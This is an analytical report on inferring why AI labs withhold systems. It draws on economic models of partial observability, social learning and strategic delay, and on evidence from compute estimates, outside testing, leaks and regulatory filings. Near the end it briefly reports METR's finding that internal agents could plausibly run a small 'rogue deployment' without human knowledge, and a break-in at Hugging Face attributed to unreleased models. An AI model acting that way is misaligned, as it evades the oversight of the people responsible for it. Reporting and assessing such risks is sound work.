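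People tend to overlook this sort of dependence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how people learn from each other's behaviour, describes correlation neglect, which means treating information from several people as independent when it has a common source. In one model it discusses, everyone assumes that each earlier person acted only on private information, although most were copying. Later observers therefore become highly confident of beliefs that may be false. Managers make a similar mistake when they treat three labs' failures to release a system as three independent judgments of the risk, except that the common source may be a chip shortage rather than a shared opinion.

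### Why a count of releases is not enough

The official can't estimate a and the release rates from the rival's release record alone, because different values can produce the same record. Suppose that on ten past occasions when observers expected a release, the rival made four, and that half of the ten systems would have been dangerous. The rival may have been able to release only 40% of the time and released whatever it had. Or it may always have been able to release, and released 80% of the safe systems and none of the dangerous ones. Its silence is no evidence of danger in the first case, where the ratio is 1, but multiplies the odds of danger by five in the second.

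Outsiders see only how often a lab releases, which is the product of how often it is able to and how often it is willing to. A lab that is able half the time and willing 80% of the time releases 40% of the time, as does one that is always able and willing 40% of the time. A longer record would give a more precise estimate of the 40% but would not help distinguish between the two explanations.

The econometrician Dale Poirier formulated this problem statistically in 1980. His model has two yes-or-no variables, y₁ and y₂. Each depends on measurable circumstances and a random term, and the two random terms may be correlated. Outsiders see only the product z = y₁·y₂, which is 1 if both variables are 1 and 0 otherwise. This is called partial observability. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier 2014) later extended the model to more than two outcomes.

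Ho (1982), in *The Cost of Partial Observability in the Bivariate Probit Model*, describes the example Poirier had in mind, a company that trains workers and then may or may not keep them. If a trainee stays, the company must have made an offer and the trainee must have wanted it. If the trainee leaves, one or both of these conditions may not have been met. Similarly, a lab's release (z) requires both ability (y₁) and willingness (y₂).

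Ho shows that a bare count cannot solve the problem. If the model has only a constant for each side, and no circumstances that vary from case to case, no amount of data can determine the two constants separately. Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, reaches the same result about language. A child may never hear a phrase because the language forbids it, because the occasion for it never arises, or because speakers prefer another wording. Zhao proves that even for a permitted phrase, the number of times it occurs determines only the product of the probability that the occasion arises and the probability that a speaker then chooses the phrase. A researcher who also records the occasions can estimate both probabilities.

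One of two ways to tell whether a lab could not or would not release a system is to find something that affects its ability but not its willingness, or the reverse. *Who presents and where?* (2020), a study of seminars at American economics departments, uses this approach. It covers 689,766 pairings of a department with a scholar, but only 1,553 seminars. When a scholar did not speak at a department, the data do not show whether the department sent no invitation or the scholar turned one down. The study assumes that a department's size affects whether it invites people but not whether they accept, and that a scholar's career age affects acceptance but not invitation. Poirier had shown that one such variable is enough in principle, though such estimates are still weaker than ones based on a record of both decisions.

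A variable like that is hard to find for AI labs. Chip supply is the obvious candidate, but a shortage affects both ability and willingness. A lab that loses chips is less able to release, and it is also less willing, because it has more reason to save the remaining chips for its own researchers. Wiggins and Poi warn in *Bivariate probit with partial observability and a single dependent variable*, a note for users of the statistics program Stata, that the model is particularly difficult to estimate when the same variables drive both sides, and that it may have no unique solution. A new law making labs liable for harm might work better, since it would change what they wanted to release without, at first, changing what they could release. Even then, the sample would be a handful of frontier labs with a few releases each, compared with several hundred thousand pairings in the seminar study.

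The other solution is to observe one side directly. Ho describes a study by Henry Farber of whether workers are not in unions because they don't want union jobs or because union employers don't want them. Farber's data recorded workers' stated preferences. About 63% of his sample were not in a union, and more than a third of these said they would like union representation, so counting every non-union worker as unwilling would have misclassified more than a third of them. Ho then compared the precision of estimates made with different amounts of information and found that the first direct evidence about either side usually helps the most. For a silent lab, that would be evidence of whether it had a working system, such as an outside test.

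### How long the silence has lasted

The length of the silence also matters, because a lab that could not release in the first month may well have had a chance by the twentieth. The economists Helios Herrera and Johannes Hörner study this kind of inference in *Biased social learning* (2013), where someone who hasn't invested may have chosen not to or may never have had the opportunity.

In the model, an investment pays off in a good state of the world and loses money in a bad one. People come across the opportunity one at a time, at random moments but at an average rate, λ, that everyone knows. Each has some private evidence about the state and invests if this evidence, together with the record of earlier investments, makes the good state probable enough to justify the cost. Later arrivals can see every investment and its date, but not whether anyone considered investing and declined.

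Suppose a week goes by without an investment. Either nobody came, or somebody came whose evidence was too weak. People arrive equally often in both states, but in the good state they are more likely to have evidence strong enough to act on, so investments come faster. A week without one is therefore slightly more probable in the bad state, and everyone's confidence slips a little. After many such weeks it has slipped a lot. In symbols, the probability that nobody has invested by time t in state θ is

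exp(−λ ∫₀ᵗ (1 − F_θ(x_s)) ds)

where x_s is the strength of evidence that a person needs at time s, and F_θ(x_s) is the probability that a new arrival's evidence falls short of it.

As people become less confident, they need stronger evidence to invest. They then invest less often in either state, so further silence is less surprising. In one of Herrera and Hörner's examples, the good state starts with a probability of 50% and an investment costs half of what it pays. If one person arrives per period on average, and private evidence is at most moderately strong, their formulas give a probability of 44% after one silent period and 30% after five. The probability then falls towards 27%, where even the strongest private evidence would not persuade anyone to invest. There is a 14% chance that nobody ever invests even though the state is good.

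For labs, the investment is a release, the good state is one in which release is safe, and an arrival is a lab becoming able to release. The model also bears on the unilateralist's curse. If only one investment can be made and the private evidence meets a fairly natural condition, someone is more likely to invest when refusals are hidden than when everyone can see them, and the result is worse on average. If the same holds for labs, a dangerous release is more likely when competitors cannot tell that others have already considered and declined it.

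Silence may have no such effect when people don't know how early or late they are. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that anyone can find out how many cars Tesla has sold, but not how many people considered a Tesla and decided against it. They discuss another model, in which people see only the number of earlier buyers and don't know their own place in the sequence. A self-reinforcing run of refusals can never start in that model, because if seeing no buyers were enough to put people off, the first person would refuse as well, and so would everyone else.

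A simpler version of Herrera and Hörner's model shows how quickly the evidence can build up. Suppose a lab gets one opportunity to release a year on average, at random times, and takes each with probability 0.8 if release is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous. These probabilities stay fixed because the labs, unlike the investors in the original model, do not learn from each other. The chance of no release in t years is exp(−0.8t) if release is safe and exp(−0.3t) if it is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio in favor of danger is exp(0.5t). It is 1.28 after six months and 2.72 after two years. A longer absence is stronger evidence because the lab is more likely to have had at least one opportunity. The chance of that is 39% in six months and 86% in two years.

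But this relies on knowing how often opportunities come. Herrera and Hörner stress that their observers can account for refusals they don't see only because everyone knows that rate. Their investors also have to decide at once, whereas a real lab can wait to see what others do.

Zhao shows that omissions are weaker evidence when the listener doesn't know how often speakers use a phrase. If a listener knows that speakers use a phrase on half of the suitable occasions when the language permits it, ten omissions in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand, and the listener can safely conclude that the phrase is forbidden. But if the listener thinks every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the probability of ten omissions is one in eleven, and the phrase may just be rare. Each further omission also adds less evidence than the one before, whereas it would add the same amount if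 the rate were known.

The effect can be worse with labs, because a lab may have no opportunities at all. Suppose the official thinks the rival is equally likely to get two opportunities a year or none, for instance because its research has stalled. The average is still one a year.

| Length of the silence | Ratio if the lab certainly gets one opportunity a year | Ratio if it gets either two a year or none |
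|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| 1 year | 1.65 | 1.29 |
| 2 years | 2.72 | 1.25 |
| 4 years | 7.39 | 1.09 |

If the rival may have stalled, the evidence of danger is strongest after about fifteen months and then weakens, because a longer silence makes it more likely that the rival has nothing to release. After the six months in the official's puzzle, the probability of danger rises from 50% to 56% or 55%, depending on which of the two assumptions is used. That is hardly enough to justify telling the minister that the rival has seen something alarming.

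## Does silence still count as evidence when each lab is watching the others?

The calculations so far gave each lab fixed release rates. An able lab in the main example releases 80% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones, whatever its rivals do. But managers with a finished system are trying to interpret their rivals' silence, and their rivals may be doing the same. Suppose four labs each have a system ready and privately think release would probably do good, but each holds back because the other three have released nothing.

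A lab that releases only after another lab has done so will stay silent at first whether the system is safe or dangerous, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Managers who notice this should ignore the silence and follow their own judgment, which favours release. But their rivals can reason the same way. If every lab followed its own judgment, any lab that could release and favoured doing so would have released already, so silence would again be strong evidence of danger and the managers should hold back. The argument can then repeat indefinitely.

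### Acting as if everyone else stays silent

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoids the regress by using Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 model of juries. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote decides the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt should therefore ask what to believe in that case, and may conclude that the others are more likely to be right. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) points out that the unilateralist's curse is the same problem in reverse, since a lab's choice makes a difference only if all the others hold back.

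Suppose 15 actors can each take a step alone. Before anyone evaluates it, the step is as likely to be good as harmful. Each actor forms a private judgment that is right 75% of the time, cannot talk to the others, and wants the step taken if it is more than 50% likely to be good. They care only about the outcome, not who brings it about.

Suppose first that every actor that judges the step favourably takes it. Such an actor knows that its choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which would happen only if all 14 had judged the step harmful. Each judgment shifts the odds by a factor of three, so 14 judgments against one leave odds of 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, to one that the step is harmful. The actor should therefore not act, even though it has no information about what the others think.

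Now suppose that everyone reasons this way and always stays silent. Silence then carries no information, the actor's own judgment still gives a 75% chance that the step is good, and it should act. Since neither rule is stable, the post looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no actor could improve on by changing its own, in which actors randomise. Let w be the probability that an actor with a favourable judgment acts. An actor whose judgment is unfavourable never does. If the step is good, any one of the others stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75w, and if it is harmful, with probability 1 − 0.25w. An actor will randomise only if it is indifferent, so when the other 14 are silent the odds that the step is good must be exactly even:

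3 × [(1 − 0.75w) / (1 − 0.25w)]¹⁴ = 1

The 3 comes from the actor's own favourable judgment. Solving for w gives 0.145, so each actor acts on a favourable judgment about 15% of the time. The 15% can be read as the share of favourable judgments strong enough to act on, since no board would decide a release at random. Actors in the earlier model with numerical estimates corrected for the curse in much the same way, by raising their threshold for acting.

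The equation also shows that, in equilibrium, the silence of 14 actors together triples the odds of harm, as much as a single unfavourable judgment does. If they had all followed their own judgment, their silence would have multiplied the odds by nearly five million. Silence still counts as evidence when actors take account of one another, but it reveals very little about each actor's own opinion.

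| Rule that the 15 actors follow | Chance that they take a harmful step | Chance that they miss a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own favourable judgment | 99% | Almost none |
| Equilibrium, if each wants at least a 50% chance that the step is good | 43% | 18% |
| Equilibrium, if each wants at least a 70% chance | 12% | 67% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Adding actors hardly changes the equilibrium. With a 50% threshold, the chance of a harmful step settles at about 42%, however large the group. Careful reasoning therefore stops the risk from growing with the number of actors, but the group still makes many mistakes. The post's author calls such actors "still rather lousy", and they would do far better by voting.

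The equilibrium is also fragile. Armstrong proves that the best strategy identical actors can share without communicating is an equilibrium. But when that strategy involves chance, one actor can change its probabilities without worsening the expected result. One lab could therefore act on every favourable judgment with no expected loss, as long as the others kept to 15%. If they all did so, the outcome would again be the one in the first row of the table.

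It is doubtful that real decision-makers reason like this. Bostrom and colleagues thought it would be surprising if people were so thoughtful, and a commenter on the post objected that the argument supports their advice to defer to the group rather than refuting it. The post's author broadly agreed, but cited some evidence that people do think this way. In one experiment, individual jurors took the unanimity rule into account roughly as the theory predicts, though the theory predicted the group's verdicts less well. A study of federal auctions found that firms bid as if they understood the winner's curse.

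### Rivals that may have nothing to release

The post assumes that all 15 actors are able to act. The calculation below is original to this report and extends the post's analysis to actors whose ability is uncertain.

Suppose that each rival is able with probability a, independently of the others and of whether the step is good. An actor deciding whether to act knows that it is able itself. A rival now acts only if it is able, has a favourable judgment and decides to go ahead, so its chance of acting is 0.75·a·w if the step is good and 0.25·a·w if it is harmful. The equation is the same as before, except that a·w replaces w. The solution is therefore a·w = 0.145, or

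w = 0.145 / a, up to a maximum of 1

If half of the rivals are able on average, an able actor should act on 29% of its favourable judgments. If a fifth are able, it should act on 73%. Once this average share, a, falls below 0.145, the actor should always follow its own judgment, because even 14 silent rivals do not outweigh it. At a = 0.1, the step still has a 59% chance of being good after all 14 have stayed silent.

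The 14 silences triple the odds of harm for any value of a above 0.145. The previous section found that silence is much weaker evidence when rivals are probably unable, but it assumed fixed release rates. Here, an able actor goes ahead more often when it has fewer able rivals, and the two effects cancel out.

They cancel only if everyone knows a. Suppose every actor makes the cautious lab's earlier mistake and believes that all its rivals are able when only a fifth of them are. Each able actor then goes ahead on 15% of its favourable judgments, when it should do so on 73%. The group misses a good step 72% of the time and takes a harmful one 10% of the time. If the actors knew the truth, those rates would be 18% and 43%.

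Only a handful of labs can build frontier systems. If there are four labs and all are able, each should act on 53% of its favourable judgments. If each of the four has only an even chance of being able, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so an able lab should always follow its own judgment. The margin is narrow, since a step it favours has a 52% chance of being good after its three rivals have stayed silent. With so few labs, a little doubt about rivals' abilities is enough to end the regress.

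The relevant value of *a* is the chance that rivals are able, given that the lab itself is. If the labs depend on the same chips and methods, a lab that has just become able should suspect that its rivals have too. If they all become able at the same time, *a* is 1 for any lab with a decision to make, and the figure is again 53%.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

The jury model gives each actor a single chance to act, but a lab with a finished system can wait a few months and see what the others do. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, study players who can do this. Only some players have an opportunity to invest, and the others don't know which ones until they invest. A player who has not invested may be waiting or may have nothing to invest in, just as a silent lab may be holding back or unable to release.

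An investment is likely to pay better when more players have the opportunity to make it. A player with the opportunity already expects a profit, but waiting might reveal that few others have the opportunity, and so prevent a loss. However, a later profit is worth less. A patient player would prefer to wait and watch if everyone else invested at once, but would do better to invest if everyone else waited, because there would be nothing to watch. So in equilibrium, players with the opportunity again randomise between investing and waiting.

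To apply this to labs, we can say that a lab has an opportunity if it can release a system and judges release to be good. Suppose there are three labs, all certainly able to release, and their judgments are again 75% accurate. A lab gains 1 by releasing a safe system and loses 1 by releasing a dangerous one, and a lab with an unfavourable judgment never releases. For a lab with a favourable judgment, releasing now is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If both rivals decided immediately, waiting one round would raise this to 0.59, because the lab could hold back if neither rival released. If waiting reduces the value by 5%, releasing and waiting are worth the same when each lab with a favourable judgment releases at once 76% of the time.

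Now suppose that no lab releases in the first round. A lab that was waiting then puts the chance that its system is safe at 46% and decides not to release. It expects to learn nothing more, because the others will now hold back too. All three labs stay silent 8% of the time if release is safe and 53% of the time if it is dangerous, a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of danger. The ratio would have been 27 if none of them had been prepared to wait. Some of the silent labs may even have had a favourable judgment.

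If each lab has only an even chance of being able to release, waiting has no value. A lab would still put the chance of safety at 60% after two silences, so it would release whatever it saw while waiting. Strategic delay, like the regress, depends on labs thinking that their rivals can act.

Chamley and Gale also show that adding players to a large group does not speed up investment and only increases the number who delay. In the limit, a period of low investment ends in a surge or a collapse. Ohio State University's *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, lecture notes on the model, adds that when the group is very large and players lose almost nothing by waiting, they almost never make a bad investment but may fail to make a good one. On average, they gain nothing from watching each other, because the delay cancels the benefit.

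When players can respond to each other almost instantly, the game ends very quickly and investment may collapse through herding. With longer intervals between decisions, investment cannot collapse this way. A lab with a finished system can respond to a rival's release within days. If several labs are holding finished systems and waiting, outsiders see no releases until one lab moves, and then perhaps several in quick succession.

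In some models, a long delay makes an investment look worse than it is. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which delay by more people is worse news and can stop investment altogether. They cite Wagner's *Who goes first?* (2018), which models investors who have information of different quality and may delay to learn from one another. In some cases they all keep delaying when they should have invested.

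### How people react when nobody has acted

Whether silence is reason enough for someone to ignore their own favourable judgment depends on what they know about their position in the order of decisions. It can be in Herrera and Hörner's model, where everyone knows the date and how often opportunities arise. *Aggregate information cascades* (Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, 2011) studies people who decide one after another in random order, without knowing their own position, and who see only how many others have acted. It proves that nobody in this setting should ignore a favourable judgment merely because no one has acted, for the reason given earlier for buyers who see only the number of past sales.

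Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck (2024) prove in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information* that following a favourable signal when nobody has acted is the best choice whatever strategy the others use. They also show that the advantage can be very small. In a group of n people who follow their signals, which are 70% accurate, the odds that an investment is good, given a favourable signal and no earlier investments, are (1 − 0.3ⁿ) / (1 − 0.7ⁿ). The odds are always more than 1 because the person may be early in the queue, where silence means little. But they fall from 1.48 in a group of three to 1.03 in a group of ten and 1.001 in a group of nineteen.

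They then ran the game in a London laboratory with 195 people, mostly undergraduates, in groups of 3, 10 and 19. In each round a computer secretly made a project good or bad with equal probability, and each person received a signal that was right 70% of the time. Participants could not see refusals and did not know their own position. Because they could have guessed their position from how long they waited for a turn, the experimenters asked them to decide in advance whether they would invest, for each signal and every possible number of earlier investments. A correct decision earned £7 if the round counted towards payment.

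In theory, everyone with a favourable signal should have invested even when nobody else had. People in this position invested 71% of the time in groups of three, but only 46% in groups of ten and 41% in groups of nineteen. In more than half of the decisions in these larger groups, people who saw no investments chose not to invest whichever signal they received. The overall investment rate was 40% in groups of ten and 37% in groups of nineteen, compared with a predicted 59% in both.

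Many people in the experiment declined to invest despite a favourable signal, so a lack of investment was weaker evidence against the project than in theory. If everyone had followed their signals, the odds that the project was good would have been 1.001 in the groups of nineteen, making investing barely better than declining. The real odds were 1.41, so the reluctant players gave up more than the theory suggests. They treated other people's inaction as evidence about the project when much of it was only the same reluctance as their own. An AI lab that holds back because others do makes a very similar mistake.

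When the project was bad, the mistake helped, because groups were slower to invest and so did better than the theory predicts. When it was good, they missed most of the benefit. In the groups of nineteen, people chose to invest in a good project 49% of the time, compared with a predicted 84%. Earlier experiments, in which people could see refusals as well as investments, had mostly found the opposite bias, with people relying too much on their own information. So the result may be specific to situations in which refusals are invisible, as they are to a lab watching its rivals.

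### Do these results apply to AI labs?

Undergraduates playing for £7 are a weak guide to how a company's managers behave, since managers have months to decide, advisers to consult and billions of dollars at stake. The bigger problem is that labs do not share one goal. In the jury model, an actor ignores the cases in which somebody else acts, because its own choice then changes nothing. A lab cares about those cases because a rival that releases first may take its customers.

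Even a modest private gain from releasing changes the equilibrium. Suppose that release is worth 1 to all four able labs if it is safe and −1 if it is dangerous, and that a lab that releases also gains a certain amount for itself, whatever the others do. If that gain is more than about 0.09, each lab releases after every favourable judgment, compared with 53% of them without the gain. If it is more than about 0.31, each lab releases even when its judgment is unfavourable, because it expects the others to release anyway. A smaller gain can have the same effect if every lab is convinced that the rest will release.

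With a private gain between those two figures, a silent lab that was able to release must have judged release unfavourably, so the regress disappears and the other labs learn a good deal from each silence. With a larger gain, every able lab releases, and silence shows only that a lab had nothing to release. Competition also increases what labs lose by waiting. In the three-lab example, no lab waits if it would lose more than about 16% of the value of release by waiting. Stronger commercial pressure makes it less likely that silent labs are waiting for each other and more likely that they cannot release. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, expects competing incentives of this kind to make a slowdown unlikely.

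The jury model also assumes that labs judge independently and apply the same threshold, but some labs rely on the same outside tests, and their standards differ. A lab with very high safety standards might withhold a system that most others would release, so its silence is weaker evidence of danger than the silence of a lab eager to sell, provided that both had a system to release.

In the models, the actors also cannot talk to each other, but labs can. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that if jurors can communicate even a little, voting their own judgment becomes an equilibrium under general conditions. But public statements can depend on each other as much as silences do. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. These endorsements can't be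 counted as four separate judgments of the risk, since some of the labs may have been waiting for another to speak first. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, had reported OpenAI's appeal three days earlier.

What a lab says does not always show whether it is choosing to hold back a release. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause with staff, coordinated with rivals if they agreed. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 service because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. If it had also released nothing new that month, an outsider could have attributed the silence to caution, a shortage of chips, or OpenAI waiting for its rivals to pause as well.

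An announced delay is most useful to rivals when the lab's reason concerns its own system, because that reason cannot be a reaction to the rivals' own silence. Anthropic gave such a reason in November, when it postponed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If Anthropic has not released that model later in 2027, it may be unable to, because it chose in November to delay training.

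## What can outsiders learn about systems that are built but not released?

Anthropic explained its delay in November, so a competitor who sees no new Claude model next year will have some idea why. The official in the puzzle has no such explanation from the silent rival, and needs other evidence to estimate *a*, the chance that the rival was able to release. Outsiders can look at what a lab would need to build a frontier system, chiefly chips, or they can look for traces of the system itself.

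### Chips, power and money

Satellites can photograph the buildings where AI models are trained, even though a model's weights fit on a few disks. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, so the researchers counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers, and three of them seemed to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that the blades were moving.

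Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assumed a four-month delay between sale and use, to estimate that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

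If the chips at both sites worked equally well together, a training run that filled Colossus 2 for one month would fill Horinger for about 14 months (8 to 32 months across the interval). A lab that could use only Horinger's chips could not finish that run within the six months of the puzzle. Outsiders rarely get closer than this to showing that a lab could not train a system. The comparison won't change quickly, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

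But the official wants to know about a lab, and the Horinger campus probably serves many users. A lab can also rent chips elsewhere. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one. National totals are even less certain. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

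Outsiders can also use reports of American labs' spending and data-centre capacity to estimate their computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts such power figures into chip counts by assuming that the chips OpenAI adds each year resemble the mix Nvidia sold that year. These estimates show that OpenAI has the machines to train a frontier system, but not what it has trained, because the same chips also serve its customers.

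A lab's small budget is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. Taboga recalls that the Chinese lab DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1's base model at about $5.6 million, plus about $294,000 for a later stage of training. Estimates for somewhat earlier Western models range from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's figures leave out the cost of earlier research, and some analysts doubt them. But when R1 came out in January 2025, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. A month earlier, an outsider judging only by DeepSeek's spending would probably have thought the lab unable to do that.

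### Demonstration without release

A lab can demonstrate what a system can do without releasing it. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased research version of Claude produced the proof. According to the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had also helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

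Mathematical proofs are unusually good evidence of what an unreleased model can do, because anyone with the mathematical training can check them without access to the model. A high benchmark score might mean only that the questions leaked into the training data or that the lab picked a test that favored its model. If a result had never been proved before, its proof could not have been in the training data.

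Labs also demonstrate capabilities by accident. Mills attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased OpenAI models. OpenAI did not want to advertise its systems this way, so the incident is harder to dismiss as publicity.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival has a hidden frontier system. A convincing demonstration would settle the question at once, but months without one should lower that estimate only gradually, if at all. If a lab with such a system had a 10% chance of demonstrating it in any given month, a year without a demonstration would lower the estimate to 22%, and two years would lower it to 7%. If the monthly chance were only 2%, the estimate would still be 44% after one year and 38% after two. For a lab that never shows unreleased work, it would stay at 50%. The official doesn't know which kind of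 lab the rival is, so even a long silence can't prove that the rival is unable to build such a system.

A demonstration doesn't prove that a lab could release the system. Outsiders who read a proof see one success, but not how many attempts failed, how much computing it took, or how much the mathematicians helped. A system that finds a great proof after a week of work on thousands of chips may be far too slow and expensive to sell. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that Anthropic can train a frontier system, which is one of the four abilities a release requires. It is little evidence that the system is reliable on ordinary work, that Anthropic could serve it to millions of people, or that adequate safeguards exist.

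### Outside testing before release

Independent testers can answer some of those questions if the lab gives them access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the broadest exercise so far. In February and March 2026, METR staff gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. In the resulting Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR concluded that internal AI agents plausibly had the means to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

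Most earlier evaluations covered a single model that was about to go on sale. This one covered whatever models the four companies were using, including any they never meant to sell, so it could in principle reveal that a company had quietly chosen not to release a model. But the headline conclusions apply to the four companies together, so an outsider who reads only those cannot tell which company had the strongest model.

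Before release, outside testers see only what a company agrees to show them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's evaluations since 2023. METR tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with the companies, but tested the DeepSeek and Alibaba Qwen models without their developers' involvement. Without a company's help, METR has to wait until a model is released. Even a test done in partnership may not tell the public about a model before its release. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is dated 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model.

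Companies may also control what testers publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of that report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, which makes the review more credible. But a company with a veto can also suppress a critical review without the public learning of it, so the absence of critical reviews is weak evidence that testers found nothing bad.

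METR later won the right to disclose whether a company had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers also know METR's main conclusions about risk, but they cannot check the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

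### Staff accounts and leaks

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that the companies were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some said the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones.

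This is direct evidence on both of the official's questions, because the sources describe systems that exist and give a reason why the public doesn't have them. The proofs also support the claim that the models are strong. More than two dozen people are less likely to be mistaken than one, though they are not independent witnesses if they heard the same rumours.

The account has weaknesses. The sources are anonymous and gave Mills no figure for "far more powerful". Some fear that executives will put profit before safety, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. The companies also lose little with investors when people believe their secret models are astonishing. In the reply Mills quotes, Anthropic's spokesperson did not dispute that stronger models exist, and told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson also pointed to the delay in training as proof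 that the company would hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Employees know more about their own lab's systems than about other labs' systems. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, guess that working as a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outsider and the company's chief executive. However, labs restrict some information even among their own staff, and employees learn about other labs mostly through gossip. A leak from inside a lab that hasn't released a system should therefore count for much more than a competitor's opinion about that lab. Insiders can also misjudge their own systems. According to Buck and Anders, ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it.

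### What labs have to file

Labs increasingly have to report on systems that only their own staff use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under all three, developers of frontier models are expected to plan for the risks of internal use and to report their safeguards and the remaining risks.

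The public cannot read most of this. Under SB 53, a lab reports every three months to the California Office of Emergency Services, and the state exempts those reports from its public records law. Under the European code, labs send their reports to the European Commission's AI Office. Maheshwari and colleagues, who propose one format that would satisfy all three regimes, would also reserve some items for regulators, such as signs that an employee might steal or misuse a model. California officials may therefore already know something about an unreleased system that British officials are still trying to find out.

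Even regulators learn about a system's risks, and only indirectly about the lab's ability to release it. A report on an internal model shows that the model exists, but not whether the lab could serve it to customers. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. If labs did this, regulators could tell from the report dates roughly when each system was ready for internal use.

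The public version of a report can also differ from the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026 under its own safety policy. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

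A previous American rule applied earlier in development. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The requirement ended when the order was revoked in January 2025 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). If no release followed a planned run, the government would at least have known that the lab had tried.

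### How far ahead are the internal systems?

Outsiders can sometimes work out, long afterward, how long a lab had a system before they saw it. The lab or its staff may mention when training ended or when employees began using the model. Outsiders have also compared test scores. The forecasting firm FutureSearch, for instance, collected scores for models that OpenAI was developing in autumn 2026 and compared them with those of Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time.

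| System | Size of the gap | What the figure compares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | End of pre-training and release in March 2023 | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | About 10 months | First known existence, under the name Q*, and release in September 2024 | Buck and Anders |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 6 weeks | Start of internal use and public announcement in 2026 | Maheshwari and colleagues |
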